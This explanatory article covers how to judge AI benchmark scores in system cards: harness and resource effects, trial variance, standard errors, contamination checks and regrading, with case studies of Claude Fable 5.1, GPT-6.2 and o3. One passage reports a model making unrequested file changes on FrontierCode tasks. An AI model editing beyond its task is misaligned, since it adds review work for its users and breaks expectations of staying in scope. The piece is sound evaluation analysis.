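# Judging AI benchmark results from system cards and other release documents

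## What release documents contain and how a benchmark score is produced

A system card, which some developers call a model card, is a document that an AI developer publishes with a new model. It describes how the developer tested the model, which risks it found, what safeguards it added and how well the model performs. The performance part consists mostly of benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as 198 multiple-choice science questions or 89 jobs to carry out at a computer's command line, with a rule for marking them.

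Businesses use these scores to choose a model, and journalists and policymakers use them to judge how fast the technology is advancing. But the developer usually runs most of the tests itself and decides which results to publish. How much a reader can rely on the scores depends a good deal on how the developer produced them and how much of the process it documented.

### From the model card to the system card

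The format was much shorter when Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed, in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, that every released model come with a record of one or two pages. Their template already had a field for intended use, including uses the developer considers out of scope, an idea they took from warning labels on food and toys. Other fields covered the test data, the reasons for choosing it, and the method for estimating uncertainty, such as averaging five runs. One of their two example cards described a program that detects smiles in photographs, which they considered fit for "fun applications" but not for judging emotion. The other compared two versions of a program that flags toxic comments. The first version had done badly on comments containing words like "gay" and "lesbian", so they wanted a new card with each release.

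"Model Cards for Model Reporting" acknowledges that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s) of the card itself" and recommends outside audits as a complement.

The results for a smile detector, which does one thing, can fit on a page, but a general-purpose language model does thousands of things and its release documents are much longer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model that the company released in June, has more than 300 pages. Benchmark scores fill the last chapter, which is over fifty pages long; the earlier chapters cover weapons, hacking, safeguards, the model's conduct and its possible welfare. Even a long document can omit evaluation conditions, however. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) points out that the original template never required developers to link each ability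 they claim to a particular benchmark, prompt and scoring method, so a developer can follow the template faithfully and still leave out the setting that produced a score.

### Who writes which document

The launch post is a short announcement that the developer writes, edits and publishes on its own website. It usually includes a few favourable scores, and these are the most widely repeated. When TechSpot covered a Claude release in September 2026, for example, it repeated the company's figures but warned readers that they were not independent proof of superiority.

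The developer also writes the system card, and may keep editing it after release. Anthropic corrected the Fable 5 card twice in its first sixteen days. One correction changed the summary's description of alignment risk, the risk from the model's own misconduct, from "low" to "very low". In another, the company acknowledged that the card described a change to one benchmark's grading that was not yet in place when Anthropic ran the published tests. A card may also be out of date on the outside work it summarises. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, and the next day corrected its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside evaluator, to match the latest version of that group's report. Anyone quoting a card should give the date of the copy they used.

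Anthropic publishes risk reports periodically, each covering all its models, and uses each system card to explain what the new model changes, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. A card's conclusions about risk can therefore rest on arguments the developer made in another document months earlier. Laws in some places now require parts of this disclosure.

The evaluator's own report is the only one of these documents that an outsider writes. The developer may still influence it, since the developer controls access to an unreleased model and may have the right to ask for confidential material to be removed (redacted) before publication.

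Six evaluators recur in these documents. METR, a nonprofit, tests how well models carry out long tasks on their own and reviews developers' risk assessments. It lists fifteen model evaluation reports, labelled by the developer's role. Twelve are partnerships, and the three without company involvement all concern Chinese models. METR takes no payment, though companies give it access and free use of their models. Apollo Research tests models for deception and hidden aims, often with access before release. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also tests models before release. For the Fable 5 card, it examined the model's hacking ability, the strength of its safeguards and its conduct.

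Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST now calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It works on models both before and after release. NIST lists a joint exercise with the British institute before one model's release, and assessments of Chinese models that were already public. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that, in November 2026, the centre had no permanent leader, its staff were reporting to the White House, and it had stopped publishing its research.

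Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis mostly test models that anyone can use. Epoch AI, a research group, runs a range of benchmarks with the same documented settings for every model and also collects results from other sources. Artificial Analysis, a company, combines several benchmarks into one index and ranks models by it.

### Building one score

Terminal-Bench 2.0 is the set of 89 command-line tasks mentioned above. To get a single percentage from it, an evaluator must make several choices, most of which can change the score for the same model.

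A benchmark score can depend on which snapshot of the model was tested. Snapshots are copies that developers save during and after training, and two with the same name may differ in ability or in willingness to help. Anthropic uses the final snapshot unless it notes otherwise. For some biological-weapons tests, it has reported using an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot, because a model that refuses a task gets the same mark as one that cannot do it.

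A language model only produces text, so to run a command it needs software, called a harness or scaffold, that passes the command to a computer, returns the output and asks for the next step. The harness also contains the instructions, the tools and the limits. In an essay on why benchmarking is hard, Epoch AI reported that changing only the harness made a difference of up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 on a popular coding benchmark, and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. Using one standard harness for all models makes the comparison cleaner, but a harness built for a particular model may show more of what that model can do. Epoch AI avoids this choice on its Terminal-Bench page by listing each result under both the model and the harness.

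The programming interface used to connect to the model can also affect the score. On a simulated customer-service test, MiniMax, another Chinese developer, found a gap of 23 percentage points between its own interface and the standard one.

The computing resources available to the harness also affect the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports results for Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource allocations, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. The most generous setup scored 6 points higher than the strictest. This is partly because a brief spike in memory use kills an attempt under strict limits, and infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5% as the limits loosened. But above about three times the recommended resources, the model also began to solve tasks by methods that would otherwise have failed. Strict and generous limits reward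 different approaches, and in that sense they are different tests. On one statistics task, for example, some models start by installing a large collection of software packages, and under strict limits they run out of memory before writing any of the solution. A model that does the mathematics from scratch succeeds under those limits.

Reasoning effort is a setting for how much computation the model spends thinking before it answers. More effort generally costs more and often raises the score, but not reliably. Another correction to the Fable 5 card was that the model had done best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, at "high" effort rather than "max". The setting an evaluator chooses may also never reach the model. Epoch AI found that when it accessed one open model through an intermediary and Amazon's cloud service, the setting was lost and the model performed the same at all three effort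 levels.

Models also vary from one attempt, which evaluators call a trial, to the next, because they pick their words partly at random. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 trials of three models on coding tasks in two harnesses. The score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked, while many published improvements are only 2 or 3 points. Some variation remained even at a "temperature" of zero, the setting meant to remove the randomness.

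A grader then scores the model's answers. For multiple-choice questions, a short program looks for the letter. For code, hidden tests check whether the program behaves correctly. For open-ended answers, a second language model is often the grader, which makes the choice of grader one more setting. Graders and task instructions contain mistakes. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks. After they repaired the defects, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points.

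The last step is to average the trials for each task and then average the tasks, which still involves decisions. If the connection fails halfway through an attempt, the evaluator can count it as a failure or run it again. If some tasks will not run, the evaluator can drop them, as OpenAI did when it reported results on 477 of a benchmark's 500 problems. An evaluator who has tested several settings must also choose which to report. For its index of overall capability, Epoch AI takes each model's highest score on a benchmark across settings, which suits an estimate of the upper limit but overstates how well the model performs in ordinary use.

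### How uncertain the number is

The standard error is the usual measure of how far a score might have landed from its true value by chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formulas. For a single trial per task with answers marked right or wrong, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where *p* is the score and *n* the number of tasks. Suppose a model completes 60% of 89 tasks. The standard error is then 5.2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so it runs from roughly 50% to 70%.

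Running every task several times seems the obvious remedy, and it helps, but only up to a point. Miller divides the uncertainty in two. One part comes from the model's inconsistency on a given task, and repetition wears it down. The other comes from the choice of tasks: a different set of 89 might have suited the model better or worse, and no number of attempts at the present set will reveal that. With *K* trials per task, the variance (the square of the standard error) is

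$$\frac{V_{\text{tasks}} + V_{\text{repeats}}/K}{n}$$

In Miller's worked example, the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the tasks. The variance between tasks is then 1/12, and the average variance between trials of the same task is 1/6. Compared with one trial per task, two trials cut the total variance by a third, four by half, and infinitely many by two thirds. Under these assumptions, a benchmark of 89 tasks has a standard error of 5.3 percentage points with one trial per task, 3.6 with five, and 3.1 with an unlimited number.

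Five trials on each of 89 tasks make 445 attempts, but these should not be treated as 445 independent tasks, because we learn little about other tasks from repeating one. Treating them that way reduces the standard error to 2.4 points, which is too small. The same problem arises when a benchmark has many questions about one text. On DROP, a reading test of this kind, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

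A comparison between two models carries the uncertainty of both. If each score has a standard error of 3.6 points, a reader who has only the two scores needs a gap of about 10 points for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. A reader who also has the results for each task can detect a smaller difference by comparing the models task by task, because the same tasks tend to be hard for both. If the correlation between their results is 0.5, a gap of 7 points is enough. This is a good reason for developers to publish results for each task.

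Only some claims need the larger margin. NIST's *New Report* of February 2026 separates "benchmark accuracy", performance on exactly these questions, from "generalized accuracy", performance on the wider population of similar questions. The choice of tasks adds no uncertainty to benchmark accuracy, so two models can differ clearly on that measure but not on generalized accuracy. Readers nearly always want generalized accuracy, because they don't need a model to solve those particular 89 problems. Even for generalized accuracy, the standard error is probably best treated as a minimum. Its formula assumes that the tasks are a random draw from a larger population, but benchmark designers pick them by hand. The formula also doesn't cover the harness or the hardware. After its experiment with computing resources, Anthropic advised distrusting leads of less than 3 points on such benchmarks unless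 the setups are documented and match.

### Three meanings of "trustworthy"

Someone who asks whether a score is trustworthy may be asking any of three questions, and the answers can differ for the same score.

The available evidence suggests that developers often measure benchmark scores correctly. Epoch AI compared developers' scores on GPQA Diamond, the set of 198 science questions, with scores from its own runs of models from 2023 to 2025. Most agreed closely, and systematic exaggeration seemed rare. However, GPQA Diamond is about as simple as benchmarks get, with four options per question and almost no harness, so the result may not hold for long tasks with tools. Even when the evaluator is honest, the test itself may be faulty. Epoch AI puts the error rate in the first version of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, at 40% or slightly more.

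Published benchmark scores are often hard to compare with one another. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result was missing. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so there was nothing to check it against. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their figures differed by more than the 5% threshold about half the time. The comparison columns in system cards have the same weakness, because developers generally copy rivals' figures from the rivals' own publications or from public leaderboards, each with its own setup.

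A benchmark score can be inaccurate about what an agent can do and still be useful for comparing agents. When Buchanan and colleagues repaired Terminal-Bench, scores changed by up to 12 points, but the ranking of the agents stayed almost the same. The old scores had understated what the agents could do.

A standard error does not show whether a score predicts performance in use, because even NIST's generalized accuracy extends only to questions like those in the benchmark. Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to test on data that resembled a model's typical use, which was feasible for a smile detector. A general-purpose model has no typical use, so the buyer has to judge how closely the tasks, harness and memory limits resemble the intended work. Developers sometimes doubt their own tests. Anthropic plans to retire one in which models design DNA fragments that would evade screening at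 gene-synthesis companies, because it increasingly doubts that a good score means the designs would work in a laboratory.

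## The score tables in the Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 system card

Anthropic published the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. The two are one model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 is for general use, and Mythos 5.1, which has fewer restrictions, is for vetted users. Chapter 8 reports results on more than thirty benchmarks, with enough detail about the method for a reader to redo some of the arithmetic and check a few figures against other sources.

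### The summary table

The chapter opens with a fourteen-row table comparing the new model with two earlier Claude models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, and with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic used the new model's final snapshot throughout. Unless otherwise noted, it ran the model at maximum effort with default settings for randomness and averaged five trials.

The number of trials varied by test. Anthropic ran fifteen trials per task for Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, sixteen on a physics test, three on a test of office software and one on a multilingual knowledge test. Scores can also be lower at lower effort settings. On CursorBench, a coding test, Fable 5.1 scored 73.4% at maximum effort and 68.0% at medium.

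Anthropic took rivals' scores from the usual sources, the rivals' own system cards and public leaderboards, and left six of the fourteen cells for GPT-5.6 Sol empty. An empty cell is better than a score from an incompatible setup, but the table bolds the best score in each row, and in those six rows bold only marks the best Claude model.

The new model leads in nine rows. Older Claude models lead in four, and GPT-5.6 Sol leads in one, the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, so Anthropic did not choose only rows that the new model wins. The omitted tests are also a mix of wins and losses. FrontierCode and Toolathlon, on which an older Claude model did better, appear only in the body of the chapter, but so do CursorBench and FrontierSWE v2, on which Fable 5.1 came first.

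HealthBench Professional, a set of clinical conversations, is one of the rows where Fable 5.1 scores lower than Fable 5, with 62.1% against 63.3%. These scores include a penalty for long answers. The table leaves out the scores before the penalty, which were 74.2% for Fable 5.1 and 68.9% for Fable 5. Someone who reads only the table will think the model got slightly worse at clinical work, when its answers actually got better but longer.

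### Who ran each test

Anthropic itself ran the tests for nine of the fourteen rows. Artificial Analysis ran two tests of professional work, GDPval-AA v2 and AA-Briefcase, and the ARC Prize Foundation ran the two sets of ARC-AGI puzzles. The last figure comes from the leaderboard for AutomationBench, a benchmark owned by the software company Zapier that tests business workflows such as updating customer records.

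The body of the chapter has more outside results. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, measured every score and cost on CursorBench itself, with the same harness its customers use. Proximal, which owns FrontierSWE v2, ran the benchmark's 34 very long engineering tasks, on which the strongest models often work for close to 20 hours. It gave every model the same harness, maximum effort and five trials. On a scale from 0 to 1, Fable 5.1 scored 0.57, Opus 5 0.52, Fable 5 0.48 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.32. The card doesn't name who ran FrontierCode, which belongs to Cognition. Anthropic probably ran at least some of the trials, because it tried adding an instruction to the test.

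When a benchmark's owner runs the test, the developer can't pick the settings or choose among several runs, and the owner usually tests all the models the same way. The developer still decides which outside results to report. The owner can also keep the tasks private, as Zapier does for its leaderboard. This protects against contamination, where a benchmark's tasks or answers are in a model's training data or the model can look them up during the test. But readers can't check private tasks for mistakes.

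The Legal Agent Benchmark, by the legal software company Harvey, has public and private tasks, so comparing scores on the two gives a rough test for contamination. On 1,235 public tasks, in Anthropic's own harness, Fable 5.1 met every requirement 19.1% of the time. Artificial Analysis ran 120 private tasks in a different harness, at slightly lower effort, and got a score of 16.7%. With 120 tasks, the standard error is about 3.4 points, so the 2.4-point difference is not evidence that the public tasks had leaked.

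### Comparing two scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0

Terminal-Bench 4.0 is a successor to the 89-task command-line benchmark described earlier. It has 66 tasks, many of them in science and engineering, such as physics simulation and formal proofs. Anthropic ran them in Claude Code, its own harness, at maximum effort. Fable 5.1 completed 55.8% and Opus 5 completed 52.3%, with fifteen trials per task. Anthropic reports standard errors of 1.6 to 2 points across the models.

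Suppose the standard error is 1.8 points for each of the two. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{1.8^2 + 1.8^2} \approx 2.5$$

The 3.5-point gap is then about 1.4 standard errors. Two equally good models would show a gap at least this large, in either direction, about one time in six, so a reader can't conclude from these scores that Fable 5.1 is better than Opus 5 at this kind of work. A reader can conclude that it is better than Fable 5, which scored 42.0%, because that gap of 13.8 points is more than five standard errors.

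The standard errors themselves are probably too small for the question most readers have. Fifteen trials on 66 tasks make 990 attempts. If all 990 were independent, the standard error for Fable 5.1 would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.558 \times 0.442}{990}} \approx 1.6 \text{ points}$$

The same formula gives 1.9 points for Mythos 5.1, which had ten trials per task. These results match Anthropic's range, so Anthropic probably counted repeated trials as separate tasks. The other possibility is that every model had about a 50% chance of passing nearly every task, which is hard to believe.

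With the same assumptions as in the earlier example, Miller's formula gives a standard error of 1.3 points for performance on these exact 66 tasks and 3.8 points for performance on similar tasks in general. If the two models' errors are independent, the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 is about 1.9 times its standard error for these exact tasks and 0.7 times for similar tasks. Both are below the usual significance threshold of about two.

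On a sister benchmark, Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, Anthropic gives standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points, about double, although the number of attempts was similar. It explains that on two-thirds of the 70 tasks, a given model succeeds either at least 80% or at most 20% of the time, so most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. Treating the attempts as independent would have given a standard error of only 1.9 points for Fable 5.1, so Anthropic seems to have used the more cautious method. Even with the larger standard errors, Fable 5.1's lead over Opus 5 is clear. The scores were 52.6% and 29.0%, a gap of roughly four standard errors of the difference.

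A task-by-task analysis could settle the closer comparison, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, because difficulty that affects both models equally cancels out. A reader would subtract Opus 5's success rate from Fable 5.1's on each of the 66 tasks and measure how much the differences vary. The average difference is 3.5 points. If the standard deviation is 15 points, the standard error is 15/√66, or 1.8 points, and the gap is 1.9 standard errors. If the standard deviation is 30 points, the gap is less than one standard error, and the lead probably comes from a few tasks that happened to suit Fable 5.1. The card doesn't include results for each task, so readers can't do this calculation.

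The card reports that on FrontierSWE v2, Fable 5.1 had the best score on 22 of the 33 tasks for which every model had a result. If the four models were equally good, each would lead on about eight. This is more persuasive evidence of a lead than Fable 5.1's 0.05 advantage in average score across 34 tasks, for which the card gives no standard error.

### Checking the card against a leaderboard

Anthropic prints its own figures for the two older models next to those from the public Terminal-Bench leaderboard, which are based on five trials in Claude Code. Readers can also make a later check using two Snorkel AI lists. *Agentic Coding* shows a Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard with each entry's effort, harness and cost, and the other list includes Fable 5.1.

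| Model | Anthropic's card | Leaderboard quoted in the card | Snorkel AI's later list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 60.9% | – | – |
| Fable 5.1 | 55.8% | – | 57.9% |
| Opus 5 | 52.3% | 51.8% | 53.9% |
| Fable 5 | 42.0% | 44.5% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 37.3% | – |

The figures for Opus 5 are half a point apart. For Fable 5, Anthropic's score is 2.5 points lower than the leaderboard's, which makes the new model's improvement look like 13.8 points instead of 11.3. But a leaderboard score from five trials has a standard error of at least 2.7 points by the generous method, so chance can easily explain the difference. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Fable 5 scores higher in the card (24.7%) than on the leaderboard (21.4%), so there is no pattern of Anthropic marking down its older model.

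This comparison shows that Anthropic's setup gives normal results for models that others had already tested. The card quotes no leaderboard score for Fable 5.1, but Snorkel AI's list includes one. On that list, Fable 5.1 leads Opus 5 by 4.0 points, close to the 3.5-point lead in the card. The list also puts Opus 5 about two points above the leaderboard figure Anthropic quoted, so the outside scores vary a little too.

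On Toolathlon, a test of office software, the card's scores for two older models, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, were three to four points higher than the leaderboard's. Anthropic explained that the benchmark owners' harness had produced no record of any work in 8 of Sonnet 5's 324 attempts and 11 of Opus 4.8's 324, and that the leaderboard counts these as failures. A reader can check this explanation by excluding the empty attempts, which raises Sonnet 5's leaderboard score from 71.6% to 73.4%, against 74.7% in the card, and Opus 4.8's from 76.2% to 78.9%, against 79.9%. The remaining differences are small enough to be chance.

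A check like this only works if both parties use the same version of the test. On OSWorld 2.0, where the model operates a computer through screenshots, the card reports that Opus 5 fully passed 39.6% of tasks, while Snorkel AI lists 44.3%. Anthropic used the benchmark's August 2026 release with further corrections to the tasks and grading, and warns against comparing its results with those from earlier releases. The corrections might explain the gap of nearly five points, but the two scores alone aren't enough to tell.

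### The rival's score

GPT-5.6 Sol's 37.3% is harder to interpret than the Claude scores, because the leaderboard entry used Codex CLI, OpenAI's own harness. The card includes no run of Sol in Claude Code or of a Claude model in Codex CLI.

Results from an older version of the benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, suggest how much the harness can affect scores. On its leaderboard, Fable 5 scored 83.1% in Claude Code and 80.4% in Terminus 2, the benchmark's own harness. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in Codex CLI and 78.2% in Terminus 2. Each model did better in its own developer's harness, and the choice of harness changes which model leads. GPT-5.5 is 0.3 points ahead when each model uses its developer's harness, but Fable 5 is 2.2 points ahead when both use Terminus 2.

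A developer's published figure can be even higher. According to R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026), OpenAI reported 88.0% for GPT-5.5 on version 2.1, while the Fable 5 card listed its score as about 81% to 83% in a common harness.

Differences of three to seven points can't account for Fable 5.1's 18.5-point lead over Sol on Terminal-Bench 4.0. But that lead also depends on the benchmark's version. Terminal-Bench's published results for version 3.0 put Sol at 34.4% and Fable 5 at 33.8%, while its leaderboard for 4.0 puts Fable 5 about seven points ahead. Anthropic notes that 4.0 allows more time, and more memory and processing power on a few tasks, which may have helped the Claude models more than Sol. This is a guess, because the set of tasks also changed, from 74 to 66.

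Fable 5.1 has no lead over Sol on version 2.1. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) reports 85.8% for Sol and 85.0% for Fable 5.1, both in Terminus 2. Sol cost $1.02 per test and Fable 5.1 cost $3.07. Strong models now solve most of that version's tasks, so it may no longer separate them. A customer whose work resembles these older, easier tasks could reasonably choose Sol because it is cheaper, even though the card's table shows it far behind.

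### Possible leaks

ArXivMath tests research-level mathematics with problems that MathArena, its owner, builds from the abstracts of recent papers. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on the 49 problems from June 2026, and it scored 91.3% without tools. GPT-5.6 Sol has 86.7% on MathArena's leaderboard. Mythos 5.1's training data also runs to June 2026, and Anthropic acknowledges that it may include some of the abstracts but did not check. A model trained on an abstract might have memorized the answer. Each problem is worth about two points, so two or three memorized answers would be enough to account for the lead over Sol.

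Readers can't search Anthropic's training data, but they can check for contamination indirectly, because MathArena makes a new set of problems each month. If the model scored clearly lower on problems from July onwards, that would suggest contamination, unless other models' scores dropped too.

A model that can search the web may find the answers to Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 difficult questions in dozens of subjects. Anthropic blocked more than seventy sites and pages, which it lists in an appendix, including the file-sharing site Hugging Face and its copies, homework-help sites, web archives and a translation service that could get around the block. The model could open only addresses that had already appeared in its search results or on pages it had visited. Claude Opus 5 then reviewed every transcript, and Anthropic marked an answer wrong if the review confirmed that the model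 had found it on a page about the exam.

These measures can only lower the score, while a leak that got past them would raise it. Readers can inspect the blocklist but not the transcripts, and the card doesn't state how many answers Anthropic marked wrong. But Fable 5.1 scored 60.9% without tools and 65.0% with them, so answers copied from the web probably account for no more than about four points. The measures don't protect the no-tools score from questions that were already in the training data.

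### Changed questions, tasks and time limits

The physics benchmark CritPt consists of 71 problems written by active researchers. Anthropic had experts correct 31 that were ambiguous, incomplete or misprinted, and calls the result CritPT-Corrected. Clearer questions should raise any model's score, so results on the corrected version aren't comparable with those on the original. The corrections may also favour Claude, depending on how Anthropic found the 31 problems. If reviewers concentrated on problems that Claude had got wrong, they would have fixed more of the faults that lowered Claude's score than of those that lowered other models' scores. Anthropic doesn't explain in the card how the problems were selected, and since the corrected version is internal, outsiders can't test other models on it.

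Claude Opus 4.8 graded the physics answers, and a Claude grader might be lenient towards another Claude model. The risk is fairly small here because each problem has one correct answer (a formula, a number or a short program), and the grader only had to compare the model's answer with it.

In ProgramBench, the model receives a finished program and its documentation and has to write source code that behaves the same way. Anthropic left out 34 of the 200 tasks because the original program scored below 90% on the hidden tests. For the remaining 166, it used only the tests that the original passes. These exclusions don't depend on any model's performance, so they should raise every model's scores without favouring Claude. Anyone who has the benchmark can apply them.

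Anthropic also dropped the six-hour time limit. This can only raise scores, and it helps slow models most. Models at maximum effort tend to be slow. Fable 5.1 scored 87.6%, Fable 5 86.3% and Opus 5 85.4%, so a modest number of runs finishing after six hours could have changed the order. The card gives no scores with the limit in place. A chart in a later section, on teams of agents, shows how the score grows with working time. However, Anthropic calculated those times from the amount of text processed instead of using a clock, so the chart gives only a rough idea of where a six-hour limit would fall.

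### Graders and what they count

DeepSWE has 113 long programming tasks, written from scratch to avoid contamination. Fable 5.1 scored 67.4%. Anthropic read attempts marked as failed and found that some were correct. The hidden tests often fit one particular solution and rejected others, including some that added checks for invalid input. This lowers the score, and Anthropic reported it without adjustment.

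However, the card mentions only a review of failed attempts. Tests that reject good programs may also accept bad ones, and a developer who reads only the failed attempts won't find the bad programs that passed. To check the claim properly, a reader would need a sample of both passed and failed attempts, but the card doesn't include the attempts or a count of the wrongly failed ones.

In each FrontierCode task, a model must change an open-source project in a way that its maintainers could accept without further editing. On the larger of the two sets of tasks in the card, Fable 5.1 scored 63.6% at medium effort and lower at higher settings. It got more of the tasks right as effort increased, but it also made more unrequested changes, such as an edit to a documentation page, and an attempt fails if it changes any files outside the task.

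The rule understates Fable 5.1's skill at programming, so the score is unfairly low for a reader who only wants to measure that skill. But unrequested changes make more work for someone who has to review them, and for that reader the score should include them. Anthropic found that an instruction to be brief reduced the problem, but it published the result of the official test.

Anthropic departed from its standard configuration by quoting the score at medium effort, where the model did best. It quotes Fable 5 at xhigh, its second-highest setting. Picking the best of several settings slightly inflates a score, because the best result is partly luck. Fable 5 still scored higher, at 64.9%. The card includes a chart of scores and costs at every effort level, so readers can look up the setting they intend to use.

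DRACO grades research reports against detailed criteria. Its original grader, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, is no longer available, so Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 instead. The DRACO paper reports that changing the grader can move scores by 10 to 25 points without changing the order of the systems, so Anthropic warns that its figures aren't comparable with the published ones.

For GDP.pdf, a test on professional documents, Anthropic reports the average share of requirements the model met (85.4% without tools) instead of the share of tasks on which it met every requirement. The second figure can be far lower. On the public legal tasks, Fable 5.1 met 90.8% of the requirements but met every requirement on only 19.1% of the tasks. A law firm that wants finished work would care more about the 19.1%.

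### Benchmark reporting for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4

OpenAI divides the material differently. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers the models' biological, hacking and self-improvement abilities, along with safeguards and internal use, while the launch announcement gives the scores that a customer would compare. Mowshowitz's section-by-section review of the card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), discusses no general capability chapter like Anthropic's.

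Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) summarises that announcement. OpenAI reported that on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at 5% of Fable's cost. OpenAI also noted that the leaderboard score for Fable 5.2 leaves out nine tasks on which a weaker model had taken over, which could have raised or lowered the average.

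The choice of rival also matters. Snorkel AI lists GPT-6 Astra at 34.2% on Agents' Last Exam and Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, at 38.2%. If OpenAI measured its 5.2-point gain from the same starting figure, GPT-6.2 Astra scores about 39.4%, only about one point above Opus 5.5.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) places GPT-6.2 Astra first on Terminal-Bench-Science, which gives outside support to OpenAI's claim to the best result on that benchmark. Its overall index also allows readers to compare Google's Gemini 4 with other models without relying on Google's own figures. At their highest effort settings, Gemini 4 Carbon scores 60 points and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 59. GPT-6.2 Astra scores higher than both, and Fable 5.2 ranks first.

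OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. Anthropic's system card gives two scores for Fable 5.1 on that benchmark, 77.9% with credit for partly finished tasks and 41.7% without. To compare the two models, a reader has to find out which scoring rule OpenAI used and which release of the tasks it ran.

The announcement also reports scores on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 87.8% for Fable 5.1. Vellum, a software company that reproduced the table, adds a disclosure by Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, that OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to part of it. This is a reason to want a separate score for the part that OpenAI can't see, though it doesn't show that the model trained on the problems.

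OpenAI puts some scores in its system cards and corrects them. The public change log in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) records new HealthBench values nineteen days after publication, because the original tests used a wrong setting. The card gives 95% confidence intervals for one set of tests on resistance to misuse. It also warns that the comparison scores for older models may come from later versions than those OpenAI first released. A reader who compares two cards may therefore mistake a change in an older model for a difference in the test.

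Readers cannot repeat some of the tests in the GPT-6.2 card. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one called Bio-Probe, in which the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 results from seven academics who had not yet shared them publicly. The model is therefore unlikely to have seen the answers in training, which is an advantage over the ArXivMath problems in Anthropic's card, but 21 results is a very small sample.

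## Whether the tested model is the released model: o3, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Fable 5

An accurate score can still mislead customers if the developer tested a different model from the one it releases. OpenAI changed o3 between its announcement and its release. Meta advertised Llama 4 Maverick using a score from a special version of the model. Claude Fable 5 has safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model, so its score depends on how the tester counts those requests.

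### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, about four months before customers could use it. It reported that the model had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Most rival models scored around 2%. On 18 April 2025, two days after the release, Epoch AI published its own result of close to 10% for the released version, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*.

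OpenAI had run the December test without Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists possible reasons for the gap, including OpenAI's use of a more powerful harness and more computation per problem. The problems may also have been different. Business Ghana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* quotes Epoch AI as saying that the November 2024 version had 180 problems and the February 2025 version had 290.

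The change of problems alone doesn't seem to explain the gap. A model that solves 25.2% of 180 problems solves about 45. If the larger set includes those 180, the same model would solve at least 45 of the 290, or 15.5%, even if it failed every new problem, but the released o3 solved about 10%.

The best evidence that the released o3 was a different model comes from another benchmark, ARC-AGI, on which ARC Prize tested both versions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the December version scored 75.7% on the first set of puzzles, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Its *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released model scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. At high effort, the released model answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize left this result off its leaderboard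 because too many answers were missing. The answered puzzles also tended to be easier, so 82% is probably higher than the model would have scored on all 100.

OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the December version. OpenAI had tuned the released model for chat and products, enabled it to read images, and allowed it less computation. It had also trained the December version on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, but had not trained the released model on it directly. The drop on the puzzles therefore has several possible causes, and one of them, the training data, may not apply to FrontierMath.

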